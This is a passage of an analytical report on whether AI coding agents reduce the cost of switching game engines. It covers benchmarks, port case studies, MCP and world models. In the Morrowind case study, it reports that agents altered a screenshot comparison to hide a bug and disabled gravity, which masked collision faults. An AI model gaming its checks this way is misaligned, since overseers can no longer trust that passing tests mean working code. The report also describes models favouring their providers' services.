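- **Playability (25%)** covers whether recorded inputs can carry a player through the game. The testers also run it with no inputs, to catch a game that finishes by itself.
- **Structure (15%)** covers whether the required content is there and matches the original's organisation.
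- **Visual quality (15%)** covers how the game looks in play.
- **Stability (10%)** covers errors and crashes.

The agent labels objects in its Unity project as the player, a hazard and so on. The testers' program can then read positions, contacts and health from any version of the game, however the agent built it.

| Model | Total | Structure | Stability | Mechanics | Playability | Visual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
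| Claude Opus 5 | 72.40 | 90.53 | 88.60 | 70.66 | 65.88 | 58.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.85 | 82.87 | 76.80 | 63.26 | 51.44 | 31.60 |
| Grok 4.6 | 59.04 | 78.76 | 77.50 | 61.71 | 50.26 | 35.40 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 51.23 | 50.27 | 55.20 | 57.31 | 50.39 | 36.78 |
| MiniMax M3 | 49.62 | 42.74 | 50.32 | 53.44 | 48.31 | 49.28 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 44.33 | 63.13 | 58.30 | 50.37 | 38.32 | 12.13 |

Opus 5, the best agent, fell 27.6 points short of a perfect score. It lost 10.3 of those points on mechanics, 8.5 on playability, 6.2 on visual quality and only 2.6 on structure and stability combined. Its Unity projects usually had the right parts and ran reliably, but their rules and appearance still needed work.

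A score of 72 does not mean the agent saved 72% of the work, because Chen and colleagues did not measure how long a developer would need to finish the ports, and the remaining faults could be the slowest to fix. They call this part of the benchmark an initial study. Their automatic tests matched human judgement with 92.59% accuracy, but they checked this on newly built games, not ported ones. The benchmark also covers only moves from Godot to Unity, whereas most of the studios that threatened to leave in 2023 would have gone the other way.

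The scores are probably too low for the best agents. The six models don't include Claude Fable 5, which did much of the work on Bun. Newer models have also come out since, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 in November. According to Google (2026), Argon worked unattended overnight to speed up a 200,000-line Python program. Speeding up a program is a different task from porting a game, but this program has far more code than any game in SWE-Game.

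### Agents on existing games

Amber (2026), a company that sells game ports, used agents to rebuild the opening of a much larger game, *The Elder Scrolls III: Morrowind*, in Godot. The agents worked from OpenMW, an open-source remake of the game's engine with 655,000 lines of C++. One senior engineer directed them for 24 days, and the result is playable from the prison ship where the game begins to the first village.

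The project ended with 180 automatic checks, but the game could pass its checks and still have bugs. With 170 checks passing, players could still open the inventory in a scene where OpenMW locks it. An agent had also altered a screenshot comparison to hide a faulty name label over a character. One screenshot from the engineer revealed four interface bugs that the checks had missed. Amber then built an agent that plays both versions through their normal controls and compares the results. Its first full run found the inventory bug.

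Some shortcuts caused problems much later. Early on, an agent had in effect switched off gravity, which hid a group of collision bugs. When the team restored gravity two and a half weeks later, four checks failed at once and characters sank through the surfaces they stood on.

The port is still incomplete. Its interiors look warmer than OpenMW's, and some windows run off the edge of the screen. Only 12 of the 27 character skills work from start to finish. The agents slowed down, from about 29,000 new lines of code in the first week to 6,000 in the fourth, partly because they shifted towards corrections. Amber also found that each feature used more tokens as the code grew, because agents had to read more before changing anything.

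Amber calls its access to a complete open-source reference a luxury that most ports never get. A studio moving its own game has partial access. It has all its own scripts and can make them log what happens, but if the game runs on Unity, it usually can't see inside the engine's physics or lighting.

An old game's developer can sometimes judge a port from memory. In *Porting my 1993 Amiga game to Godot*, the developer rabahs describes getting a playable Godot version from Claude Fable 5 in one evening. Getting the feel right and releasing the game took a few more weekends and evenings. The movement needed little tuning because Claude had kept the game's original physics instead of using Godot's. Rabahs judged the result from thousands of hours of playing the original, and never ran the two versions side by side. A studio's designers could do the same for their own game, but a contractor probably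 couldn't.

In another widely reported port, Ammaar Reshi, who works at Google, used coding agents to bring the 2003 strategy game *Command & Conquer: Generals Zero Hour* to the iPhone and iPad. According to The Decoder's *Claude Code and Fable 5 ported the 2003 PC game*, Reshi had a first build in about 40 minutes and then spent a few hours debugging. The game kept its own engine, and the agents mainly had to connect its old graphics code to Apple's and add touch controls, so the port is weak evidence of how much work it takes to leave an engine. The game can still crash on iPads in long sessions because it uses too much memory.

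Ports take much more human time when the agent can't compile or run code. In *A Case Study in Re-engineering and Porting a Legacy Codebase*, Gaudl used ChatGPT to move a game-design tool from Apple's SpriteKit to Godot, uploading the code to a chat. The port eventually worked, but ChatGPT kept getting Godot's C# functions wrong and breaking working features, and Gaudl had to find and report the errors. In at least one session, ChatGPT had no compiler to check its code.

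### Which parts of the cost shrink?

Agents reduce some parts of the switching cost far more than others.

| Part of the cost | Effect of agents so far |
|---|---|
| Game code and editor tools | Large, especially with good tests |
| Scenes and settings | Probably large if the agent can read the files |
| Models, textures and sounds | Small, because most of them already carried over |
| Appearance and interface | Moderate, with many rounds of correction |
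| Feel and performance | Small to moderate, because people still have to play the game |
| Plug-ins from other companies | Uncertain, and it depends on the plug-in's licence |
| Staff skills | Unknown |
| Console approval | Very small |
| Contracts and trust in the new vendor | None |

3D models and textures may become easier to move for reasons unrelated to agents. Unreal Engine's *The road to UE 6* promises that the next version will fully support open formats such as glTF and USD. If Epic delivers, studios could move their assets into and out of Unreal more easily.

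Plug-ins are a bigger obstacle. AppLovin built a trial tool that uses language models to move Unity projects to other engines, but still expected plug-ins to take considerable effort. An agent can translate a plug-in if the studio has its source code and the licence allows it, though the studio then has to maintain the translation.

Console makers still have to approve each game and engine version, however quickly an agent writes the code. In *The console porting experience*, a discussion on the Godot forum, a developer whose team had moved a Godot game to the PlayStation 5 and Switch said that C# made the work harder, but couldn't explain further because of confidentiality agreements. These agreements probably also make agents less useful, since models were trained on little private console code and a studio may need permission to show them any.

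Suppose the 3,000-hour port in the earlier example takes 1,800 hours of code translation, 900 hours of tuning, performance work and playtesting, and 300 hours of console builds and approvals. The split is a guess. If agents make the code translation six times faster, slightly less than Google's lower figure, and save a third of the 900 hours, the port takes 1,200 hours and costs $72,000. A game with 50,000 lines would also need about $15,000 of agent time at Bun's cost per line. The total of $87,000 is close to the $90,000 that the earlier example assumed for a halved port.

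At that price, the mid-game studio would still move to get a better engine, but not just to save on seat fees. If the code work became free and instant and nothing else changed, the port would cost $54,000, which is less than the $69,300 saved in seat fees. Further progress on code could therefore still change some studios' decisions.

The shorter calendar time may be worth as much as the saved hours. In the earlier example, a ten-person team lost 4,800 hours of work because a port stopped it for three months. If agents finish the disruptive part in two weeks, the team loses at most 800 hours.

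### Would a large commercial game be different?

None of these ports moved a complete, large commercial game from one modern engine to another. The games in SWE-Game are tiny by comparison, and Amber rebuilt only the opening of *Morrowind*. The core of *Caves of Qud* alone has about 500,000 lines of code.

The amount of code may not be the main obstacle, though. Bun had nearly fifty times as many lines as the largest game in SWE-Game, and agents moved it successfully. They had over a million checks, but a large game has much more that only a player can judge. If a game takes 20 hours to finish and the studio plays it through after each of ten rounds of repairs, a single tester would spend 200 hours playing. An agent can replay the game overnight, but it compares only what someone thought to measure, as Amber found with its interface.

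Large 3D games also rely more on the engine for lighting, animation and physics. Even if an agent translates every script correctly, the game can look different because the new engine renders light differently. Amber's own records list the remaining difference in its interiors as a limit of the port's architecture, which suggests that more agent time alone wouldn't remove it. But large studios have the advantage of professional testers and can spread the cost of a good test system over several games.

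A studio can now test a move before deciding on it. Sumner began the Bun port as a one-week experiment that he did not expect to work. A studio can likewise have agents spend a week porting one level of its game and see how much is left to fix. Varian advised bargaining before committing to a supplier, and a cheap trial would give a studio something to bargain with even midway through making a game.

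## Do AI agents give some game engines an advantage that others cannot copy?

Coding agents do better on some game engines than on others. The best comparison so far favours Unity and Unreal over Godot, the open engine many people expected to benefit from AI agents. Any advantage also looks fairly easy to copy. Unity and Epic have matched each other's AI features within months, and a studio can connect the same outside agent to any of the leading engines.

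### The case for open engines and the browser

An agent reads the project, changes something, runs the game, looks at the result and tries again. An engine suits agents if each step is quick and doesn't require a person to click in an editor.

In theory, Godot suits AI agents well. In the maze game, the Godot scene would be a short text file that lists each coin's name, type and position. An agent can find a coin by searching for its name and move it by changing the coordinates. Godot can also run without opening a window. *GameCraft-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can build complete games, uses Godot for reasons like these. It lists the drawbacks of Unity, Unreal and GameMaker as heavier installations, proprietary licences, reliance on an editor and binary project files, which a language model can't read directly. It also notes that developers can automate those engines in other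 ways.

Some developers think the browser suits agents even better. *Why I think the era of Unity/Unreal is over* (2026) gives the fullest version of the argument, though NixieFX, which published it, makes a web-based editor and so has an interest in the answer. In a web game, the agent edits text files, and the browser loads the change within seconds. The agent can then read the error messages, take screenshots and play the game through browser automation. In Unity, it must wait for the editor to compile the code, import assets and enter Play mode, then collect the logs and screenshots through an extra layer of software.

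Suppose an agent needs 40 rounds to get the maze game right. If a browser takes 5 seconds to show each change, the agent waits a little over three minutes. If the engine takes 45 seconds, the agent waits half an hour. The difference matters to a developer who is waiting to try the next idea, but much less to one who leaves the agent running overnight.

The web also has more public code for models to learn from. NixieFX cites GitHub's 2025 figures, which show about 14.7 million new projects in JavaScript and TypeScript, the main web languages, compared with 3.2 million in C++ and C#. But it concedes that no major AI company publishes how much code in each language it uses to train its models, so the size of any advantage is unknown.

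People are already making browser games with AI. Axios describes a prompting method called the Gauntlet Loop, whose creator, Shumer, hosts many of the resulting games on a website. Most are remakes, and making one that looks original can take a lot of expensive prompting. Even NixieFX expects Unreal to remain the better choice for consoles, very large worlds and the most detailed graphics. It bets on the web for prototypes, free mobile games and casual games for at least the next three years.

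### Unity scenes can be text too

People who argue for Godot often overlook that Unity also saves its scenes as text by default, in a format called YAML. NixieFX's essay acknowledges this, although it weakens the essay's conclusion.

Unity's text scene files are harder to work with than Godot's. A single coin takes up several blocks, one each for the object, its position, its Collider and its script, and the blocks refer to each other by long numbers. The scene identifies the script by a 32-character code that Unity keeps in a separate file. An agent can edit all of this, but one wrong digit can disconnect the coin from its script. So Godot may have some advantage, but only in convenience.

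Unreal, by contrast, stores levels, materials and Blueprints in binary files, though its C++ code is text. Blueprint is Unreal's visual programming system, in which developers connect boxes with lines instead of typing code.

Unreal is a good place to test whether text helps agents, because a developer can build the same feature in C++ or in Blueprint. *CraftBench-UE* (Wu, Calderone and Tsen, 2026) tested seven models on ten gameplay features, each built both ways and judged by the same automatic tests. The agents had 40 minutes for each version. With Epic's own connection between agent and editor, they completed 65.7% of the C++ versions and 35.7% of the Blueprint versions. With Aura, a rival connection made by the researchers' own firm, they completed 71.4% and 28.6%.

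One of the features was a glide, in which a falling character slows down while using up an energy supply called Power. Seven of the failed Blueprint versions switched the ability on, and six of those used Power, but none produced the required glide. The agents could edit Blueprints, since they completed 34 of 35 attempts at five simpler jobs, such as a delayed movement, but they had trouble getting a whole feature to work.

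The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the file format. Models were probably also trained on far more C++ than Blueprint, and each agent had only one attempt and was told to play-test at most once. But text seems to help, and a studio can get that benefit without leaving Unreal by writing more of its game in C++.

### The same games on five engines

If readable files and quick starts mattered most, agents should build better games in Godot than in Unity. *From Code to Playable Systems* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with CEGame-Bench, a set of 50 games, ten for each of five engines. Godot, Defold and Roblox Studio rely mostly on scripts, while Unity and Unreal have long compiling and importing steps.

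The agent had one hour to build each game from an almost empty project, some art and sound, and a design document. The researchers tested seven configurations, each a model paired with a scaffold, three times per game, for 1,050 runs in total. A test program then played each game by sending it real key presses. The design document required every game to report facts such as the player's position, which the test program read and checked against other evidence so that a game could not earn points by reporting made-up values.

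The score that matters here is out of 90:

- **Integration (10 points)** covers whether the project builds and opens.
- **Completeness (30)** covers whether the required levels, characters and menus exist.
- **Mechanics (20)** covers whether the rules work.
- **Lifecycle (20)** covers restarting, saving and reopening the game.
- **Feedback (10)** covers whether the game shows the player what happened.

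Agents almost always delivered a game that opened, and they earned between 8.9 and 9.7 of the 10 integration points on every engine. But the test program could play through to the ending in only 16% of runs, and only 4% also preserved the player's progress and met every critical requirement. GPT-6 Astra, running in Codex, averaged 65.0 points, and none of the other six configurations averaged more than 41.0.

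Agents did best on Unity's ten games and worst on Godot's, earning 57% and 23% of the gameplay points (everything except integration). Each engine had its own games, so these averages could partly reflect which games were harder. To check this, the researchers took the five hardest games from each engine in a pair and had agents build them on the other engine too. The table compares the average scores on each pair's ten games.

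| Engines compared | Score on the heavier engine | Score on the script-based engine | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unity and Godot | 38.0 | 27.6 | Unity by 10.4 |
| Unity and Defold | 40.6 | 29.0 | Unity by 11.6 |
| Unity and Roblox Studio | 35.0 | 39.3 | Roblox Studio by 4.3 |
| Unreal and Godot | 45.0 | 23.5 | Unreal by 21.5 |
| Unreal and Defold | 49.0 | 27.8 | Unreal by 21.2 |
| Unreal and Roblox Studio | 34.0 | 25.5 | Unreal by 8.5 |

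The rows cover different games, so the table can't rank Unity against Unreal. Unity's lead over Godot was fairly steady from game to game, while Unreal's varied a lot.

### Why did the heavier engines win?

Dong and colleagues attribute the result to how much each engine checks before the game runs. Suppose an agent misspells the name of the function that removes a coin. Unity reports the faulty line when it compiles the C# script, so the agent can fix it within a minute. In GDScript, Godot's own language, the mistake may go unnoticed until the ball touches the coin, and an agent that doesn't play that far will deliver a broken game.

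Kimi K3, running in Kimi Code, illustrates this especially well. It never played its games or looked at a picture of them, and it averaged 55.7 points on Unity, 14.5 on Godot and 5.8 on Defold, where none of its games worked. Roblox Studio also fits the explanation, since its editor analyses scripts before they run, and it was the only script-based engine to beat a heavier one.

Familiarity is a rival explanation, because models may have seen more Unity projects than Godot projects. The swaps don't separate the two explanations, but they give weak evidence that familiarity isn't the main one. Far fewer developers use Defold than Godot, so if familiarity mattered most, Unity should have had a much bigger lead over Defold than over Godot, but the two leads were almost the same.

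Familiarity seems to matter in other settings. *GameSWE* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on repairing or writing 150 mods, which are player-made add-ons, for twelve released games. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 69.0% of the tasks overall, but 93.3% for Minecraft and only 40.0% for Palworld. Five of the seven models solved none of the Palworld tasks. The researchers had tried to make the tasks equally hard across games, so they suspect that the games' languages, interfaces and conventions caused the difference in results.

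Agents sometimes invented functions. In four attempts at mods for *RimWorld*, GPT-6 Astra's code did not compile because it used parts of the game's interface that didn't exist or gave them the wrong inputs. The agents couldn't run the game in this test. An engine with good documentation and a way for agents to test their code could prevent many such mistakes.

Checks that run before the game is played also have limits. *GameEngineBench* (La, Jo and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 110 C++ tasks from nine existing Unreal projects. Only 24 of the 1,210 submissions failed to compile, yet the best configuration solved just 46.4% of the tasks. Many failures involved timing or several players. 64 submissions passed every test on a single machine but failed when the tests checked what a second player's machine had received. The researchers had told the agents not to run the editor, so the compiler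 was the main source of feedback. That feedback helped the agents write valid code but didn't show whether the game behaved as it should.

### How large is the advantage in practice?

A studio would rarely ship what an agent built alone in an hour. Dong and colleagues also had engineers build every game with the help of coding agents, which took 6 to 14 hours per game. These versions averaged 87.3 out of 90, and with ten more points available for appearance, every game scored at least 92.5 out of 100. With an engineer in charge, the gap between engines in the finished games nearly disappeared. The engineers may still have needed more hours on some engines, but the published figures don't break the hours down by engine.

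Better instructions helped unsupervised agents about as much as a better engine did. The researchers wrote a skill, a set of instructions and small helper programs, that tells an agent to list what the player must be able to do, test each item by playing, and check again after every repair. On 15 difficult games across all five engines, the skill raised three models' average scores by 14.1 to 24.3 points. Unity's lead over Godot was 10.4 points. Changing engines to gain ten points makes little sense for a studio that can gain more by adding the skill. However, the researchers did not test the skill on GPT-6 Astra, which has less room to improve.

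The advantage also depends on the agent. When agents rebuilt a game called *Coolant Cargo* on Unreal instead of Roblox Studio, GPT-6 Astra's score rose by 7.0 points, from 83.0 to 90.0, while the score of DeepSeek's model, running in DeepSeek's own scaffold, rose from 10.0 to 87.9. A strong agent may need less help from the engine, in which case the gap would shrink as models improve. But GPT-6 Astra's lowest average was 49.8, on Godot's games, compared with about 70 on those of Unity, Unreal and Roblox Studio.

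Godot's one remaining clear advantage was that agents cost less to run on it. Some configurations averaged up to 65 million tokens per run on Unreal, while many Godot runs used fewer than 0.3 million. Part of the saving came from agents stopping too early, but Godot's short error messages also left agents less text to reread at every step.

The browser's speed helped less than the argument for it would suggest. About nine in ten runs finished within the hour allowed, usually because the agent decided its game was done. In every configuration, agents spent at most 13.3% of their steps playing the game and looking at it. They mostly had time for more testing but didn't use it. Faster testing is more useful to developers who will keep testing and revising.

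CEGame-Bench has several other limits:

- It covers single-player games built from a written specification, and doesn't measure whether they are fun.
- Its Godot games had to use GDScript, although Godot also runs C#, whose compiler would catch many of the same mistakes as Unity's. Some of Unity's lead could therefore vanish if developers simply changed language.
- It used Unreal 5.7, the version before Epic added its own connection for outside agents.
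- It has no browser games, so it can't test NixieFX's main claim. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) does cover 3D browser games, which people play in pairs without knowing which agent made them, but this compares the agents and not the browser with Unity.

### How quickly do engine makers copy each other?

Even a large advantage protects an engine only while its rivals lack it. The studio in the earlier example, which is halfway through a game, would switch to a rival engine with better AI only if it expected its current engine to take more than nine months to catch up.

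Engine makers have been faster than that in most cases. Unity released its current assistant in August 2025, and Epic added one to Unreal that November. Epic was about two years behind if one counts Muse, a less capable tool that Unity had sold since 2023 and that mainly answered questions and generated art.

The next step was to open the engine to outside agents. *Epic Games details how it's embracing generative AI in Unreal Engine* (Holt, 2026) reported on 17 June that generative AI would be a big part of Unreal's coming versions. Unity opened its authoring platform to coding agents about seven weeks later, in early August. By then, according to NixieFX, both companies offered an official server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), although Epic still called its server experimental.

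| Feature | Unity | Unreal Engine | Godot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant inside the editor | August 2025 | November 2025 | From outside firms such as Ziva |
| MCP server made by outsiders | 2025 | 2025 | 2025 |
| Engine maker's own MCP server | In beta by August 2026 | Experimental by August 2026 | Outside developers supply them |
| Official plug-in for Claude Code, Codex and Grok | By October 2026 | | |

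The table gives only the latest possible dates for the official servers, so one company may have been ahead by some months. The only lag it dates exactly is the three months between the two assistants, which is much shorter than the nine months in the earlier example.

Godot has no company behind it to build an assistant, so it depends on volunteers and on firms such as Ziva. This is slower in some ways, since nobody is responsible for making the tools work with each new version. But anyone can read and change Godot's code, so an outside developer doesn't have to wait for permission.

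AI features may also put some customers off. Holt notes that just over half of game developers in a survey earlier in 2026 thought generative AI was bad for the industry. Adding an assistant to an engine would not appeal to those developers.

### One agent for every engine

MCP makes it harder for any one engine to have exclusive access to agents. Each engine has a small program, called a server, that lists the actions an agent can take there, such as creating an object, changing a setting or starting the game. Each action has a name, a description and the information the agent must supply.

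In the maze game, a developer might ask Claude Code for a fourth coin. Claude Code reads the server's list of operations, finds the one that creates an object and calls it with a name and a position. The server passes the request to the editor, which adds the coin and sends back a result. Claude Code then adds a Collider, switches on its trigger setting, starts the game and reads any errors. If the developer changes from Unity to Unreal, the server and its list of operations change, but Claude Code works the same way, and the developer can keep their habits and many of the instructions written for it.

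Epic didn't get much of an edge from owning Unreal Engine. In tests by Wu and colleagues, agents completed 62.9% of all Blueprint tasks with Epic's server and the same share with the server from Aura, an outside firm that matched Epic within months. Epic's server shows the agent three general operations, through which it finds and calls the rest, while Aura's shows 176 operations at once. The comparison is imperfect because agents could also edit files directly during those tasks when using Epic's server, but not when using Aura's.

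Agents could do most ordinary coding without a server. They completed 77.9% of the C++ tasks when they could only edit files and run commands, compared with 86.1% using Epic's server and 87.9% using Aura's. In an engine with no AI features of its own, their completion rate on this kind of work would be perhaps ten percentage points lower.

Unity has accepted that many of its customers will bring their own agent. Even its in-editor assistant lets users choose among several models. Unity earns most of its revenue from advertising, so it loses little if a studio prefers Claude Code to Unity's assistant, as long as the studio still makes its games in Unity.

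### Which advantages would be hard to copy?

Other engines could copy stricter checks. Godot's contributors could add more of them, and developers can already get them by writing Godot games in C#. A clearer scene format would be harder for Unity to copy, because millions of existing projects use the current one, but an MCP server lets agents avoid the format altogether.

Models' knowledge of an engine might be a more durable advantage. According to DoNews' *Epic CEO斯维尼：AI指数级进化，游戏行业将迎来快速洗牌*, a Chinese news report from October 2026, Epic is trying to improve this knowledge directly by giving AI companies free access to Unreal's complete source code, Epic's own game content, documentation and many practice tasks, so that they can train their models to use the engine. Five of the companies are Chinese. Tim Sweeney, Epic's chief executive, said that an AI can understand Unreal's binary scene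 files through MCP. If that works well, Blueprint and other binary assets may become less of a disadvantage.

Unity could make the same offer, since it owns its source code too. Anyone can already train a model on Godot's code, which is public, though nobody has the same commercial reason to prepare good practice tasks for it. Epic could gain a lead for a generation or two of models, which now means months. The more lasting advantage would go to the engine with the most public projects, tutorials and answered questions, because a rival can't produce those quickly. That would help Unity and Unreal against any newcomer, including a new engine built around AI.

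Epic's plans for its next engine suggest a move away from exclusivity. PC Gamer's *Tim Sweeney on the future of games* (2026) reports that Epic presented Unreal Engine 6 at Unreal Fest in June 2026 as a way to make content and code portable between games and engines. Epic does not expect to release a preview until the end of 2027.

### Sweeney's forecast

Sweeney has become one of the strongest believers in AI among engine makers. In *Epic Games CEO Tim Sweeney predicts AI revolution in gaming* (Takahashi, 2026), an interview from 13 November, he expects AI to make developers up to ten times as productive. He thinks studios could then take more risks, which will produce new kinds of games, and that studios that refuse to use AI might be unable to compete.

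Epic's own results so far are smaller and less consistent. According to DoNews, some teams work about four times as fast and others about 50% faster. A new version of Epic's store application took a tenth of the usual time, and a 3D scene that used to take weeks now takes one developer a day. Yet as of January 2026, Epic's internal tests had gone badly, especially for 3D content. All of these figures come from Epic, which earns royalties on Unreal games and gains if studios make more of them.

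Change since January has been fast enough to warrant caution with benchmarks from even a few months ago. But Sweeney's forecast is about competition between studios that use AI and studios that don't. It gives a studio on Unity a reason to adopt agents, which Unity now supports, but a reason to move to Unreal only if agents stay much better there.

### Could generated worlds replace the engine?

World models, such as Google's Genie, would make the choice of engine irrelevant. In Unity, the maze game stores the number of coins as a value and draws the picture from the scene. A world model has no scene and instead predicts the next frame from the previous frames and the player's key press, many times a second. A coin disappears when a character touches it because the model predicts what usually happens.

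Unity's shares fell 24% when Google released Project Genie in January 2026. Investors were probably reacting to a threat to games in general and not judging Unity's product, because shares in Take-Two, which publishes *Grand Theft Auto* and doesn't sell an engine, also fell that day. Unity's chief executive, Matt Bromberg, responded that developers could use generated video as a first draft of a scene and then refine it in Unity.

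Unity's business has not suffered visibly since then. Revenue in the division that includes the engine was higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. But a studio wouldn't cancel its seat subscriptions while developing a game, so these figures are weak evidence of which engine studios will choose in 2028.

Sweeney doesn't expect world models to replace engines such as Unreal within three years, because of their cost. As DoNews reports his argument, generating graphics of the quality shown at Unreal Fest in real time would take a rack of graphics processors costing about $100,000, while an ordinary engine can produce the same picture on a $300 device. The rack costs more than 300 times as much. For a home device to close that gap in three years, the cost of generating a frame would have to halve about every four months.

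But players wouldn't have to buy the rack. If a data centre kept it busy for 20 hours a day over three years, the hardware would cost about $4.60 per hour of play, or roughly $91 for a 20-hour game. That is more than the usual price of $70, even without electricity, but far less than the tens of thousands of dollars per playthrough that Gamota estimated. The two estimates are too far apart to settle anything, and world models may soon be more affordable than Sweeney's comparison suggests.

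Control is a better reason to doubt that world models will replace engines soon. A designer who wants the exit to open after exactly ten coins can write that rule in one line of code, test it and rely on it. A world model might lose count. The game must also save the coin count between sessions and show the same maze to two people playing together. Ordinary engines handle this by storing such facts separately from the picture. World models may get much better at it, or developers may use an engine to keep track of the rules and a model to draw the frames. Studios that combined them this way would still need an engine, but they would use less of what Unity and Unreal offer, since rendering is one of the main things that set those two apart from smaller engines.

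Games without strict rules are more exposed to competition from world models. Someone who wants to wander through an invented city for ten minutes doesn't need a score, a save file or an exit that opens after they collect ten coins. Few of these people would have used Unity, so a world model could attract a large audience before it took customers from engine makers. Minicomputers similarly sold first to buyers whom IBM's mainframes did not serve.

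## Does AI weaken the ecosystem that holds developers to a platform?

AI weakens some of what holds developers to a platform, mainly small code plug-ins and public tutorials. But it also steers people who haven't chosen a tool towards popular ones, and it has started to make asset stores more useful. Established engines probably lose less from this than their smaller rivals, which have fewer users and no large store.

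Libraries (packages of ready-made code), asset packs, tutorials and trained freelancers help keep a studio on its engine, because many of them work with only that engine. Unity advertises more than 13,000 top-rated assets in its store. Epic's store, Fab, advertises more than 60,000 assets for Unreal Engine.

In the earlier example, neither of two studios would move alone to a better engine, because each gained $50,000 a year from sharing plug-ins and freelance staff and would gain only $20,000 from the better engine. If AI could supply more than 60% of the shared benefit on any engine, a studio that moved first would lose less than $20,000 of it, so either studio could gain by moving. That share would be hard to reach, because an agent can write a plug-in but can't so easily replace a freelance artist who knows the engine.

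### Do AI models steer developers to popular tools?

Developers often ask for a feature without saying which library to use, so the AI model chooses one. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 525 Python tasks that asked for an outside library without naming one. Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries. NumPy, a popular library for calculations, appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution didn't use it. The established data library pandas appeared in 58% of tasks. Polars does a similar job and was gaining followers on GitHub twice as fast, but no model used it.

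In a second experiment, Twist and colleagues asked each model 100 times to start each of five projects for which Python is a poor choice, such as a trading platform that has to react very quickly. Python was still the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and no model used Rust, which suits such work. The models gave better advice when asked to rank languages for these projects, putting the language they had used most in first place in only 7 of the 40 cases.

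Models also do better work with popular tools. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (Gu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 3,011 programming puzzles in nine languages, with one attempt at each. The strongest model, DeepSeek-V3, solved 80% of the puzzles in Python, 24% in Erlang and 21% in Racket, the last two of which are rarely used. In a second test, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and a third assistant tried to build 17 small applications with each of six sets of web tools, while the researchers only passed back error messages. Applications built with the most popular sets often worked within three attempts, but many built with the least popular sets took more than five or never worked.

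Gu and colleagues expect a feedback loop in which developers move to the tools that AI handles well, write more public code with them, and so improve the next models' training data. Their experiments measure the gap in AI's success between tools, but not whether developers move. Part of that gap comes from the test itself. Most of DeepSeek-V3's failures in Erlang and Racket were programs that didn't compile, and a current agent would see the error and try again. Better models had also closed much of the gap for moderately popular languages. The weakest model solved 37% of the puzzles in Python and 2% in Rust, while DeepSeek-V3 solved 80% and 71%. Godot has a lot of public code, so its position is probably closer to Rust's than to Erlang's.

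Models from 2026 still have strong favourites, but these aren't always the most common tools. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, sent Claude Code 2,430 requests that named no products, across four new projects. Claude Code picked GitHub Actions for automated building and testing 94% of the time and Stripe for payments 91% of the time. But for managing an application's data, it never made the long-popular Redux its first choice and mostly picked the newer Zustand. Ong and Vikati can't tell whether a favourite is better or just more frequent in the training data. Their firm, Amplifying, sells services that help tool makers get agents to use their products, so it gains if vendors worry about these choices.

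Some models also favour their owner's products. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 20 kinds of task, such as storing files or translating text, that several cloud companies' services could handle equally well. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google's services more often than three unconnected models did, by 18.8 percentage points when it wrote code in a single answer and by 39.2 points when it worked as an agent. All seven company-linked models tested as agents chose their owner's services more often than the unconnected models did.

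The models also tended to keep using the provider in a project's first file. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service there, about 90% of its later choices were also Google services, even for unrelated jobs. When the researchers chose the first file's provider themselves, in tests of three models, later files mostly used the same one, whichever company it was. This favours whatever engine a project already uses.

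Giving models current information doesn't reliably remove the bias. When Catal and colleagues listed the documented alternatives in random order in the prompt, the models still leaned towards their owners. But a modern agent can get more information than that by searching the web and reading the documentation. The newest OpenAI model tested was GPT-5.4, which the GPT-6 models have since overtaken. Newer agents may still behave similarly, since Amplifying found that OpenAI's Dots builds apps on OpenAI's own platform by default.

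Agents use a wider range of libraries when they work on existing projects. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 changes that agents had proposed to public projects. The agents used 3,988 different outside libraries, compared with a few dozen in the earlier experiments. Only 1.3% of the changes added a new library to a project, so the agents were mostly working with libraries the developers had already chosen. Steering should therefore matter most at the start of a project, when switching also takes the least work.

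Written instructions may change the choice as well. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) describes a planned experiment on this. In one test, agents will be instructed to reuse an outside library without being told which one, to see whether more than half of the choices go to the same library.

None of these studies asked an agent to choose a game engine, but the effect on a new engine could be significant. Suppose 100 studios are starting a game, and 20 would pick the new engine if they all chose for themselves. If 40 of them leave the choice to an agent that suggests the new engine only 5% of the time, the engine gets 14 studios instead of 20. Catal and colleagues' results suggest a further risk if an AI company ever sells its own engine, since the company's agent might favour that engine. None of the leading AI companies sells a conventional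 game engine now.

AI is also changing another complement, public answers. Developers asked 112,934 new questions a month on Stack Overflow in 2022 and 986 in September 2026, according to Malo and colleagues, although the decline had started years before ChatGPT. If people stop asking in public, Unity's and Unreal's lead in answered questions becomes even harder to close, and a new engine has to rely on good documentation and sample projects.

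### Building a plug-in instead of buying one

Agents can also write what a developer used to buy. *The Customer Is the Builder*, by Malo and colleagues, is the broadest attempt to measure this. They split the claim into four steps: agents become more capable, people write more software, more of that software competes with paid products, and customers stop buying. Each step could fail to happen even if the earlier ones did, so they collected different public data for each.

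There is fairly strong evidence that people are writing more software. On PyPI, the main catalogue of free Python libraries, the number of new packages grew by 26% a year before ChatGPT and by 1% a year from December 2022 to January 2025. Growth then rose to 23% after the first preview of Claude Code in February 2025. On the equivalent catalogue for Rust, growth rose from 19% to 123%. Malo and colleagues warn that the arrival of agents is "not a causal experiment". Spam, new catalogue rules or a different mix of developers could also explain the growth. Growth still sped up when they moved the assumed starting date by up to six months either way, but the best-fitting date differed between catalogues.

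A search for open-source alternatives to 12 commercial products, chosen in advance, found 575. This total is an upper limit, because an automatic screen judged some of the matches. Developers started a third of the alternatives after February 2025, including all six alternatives to Screen Studio, a simple screen recorder.

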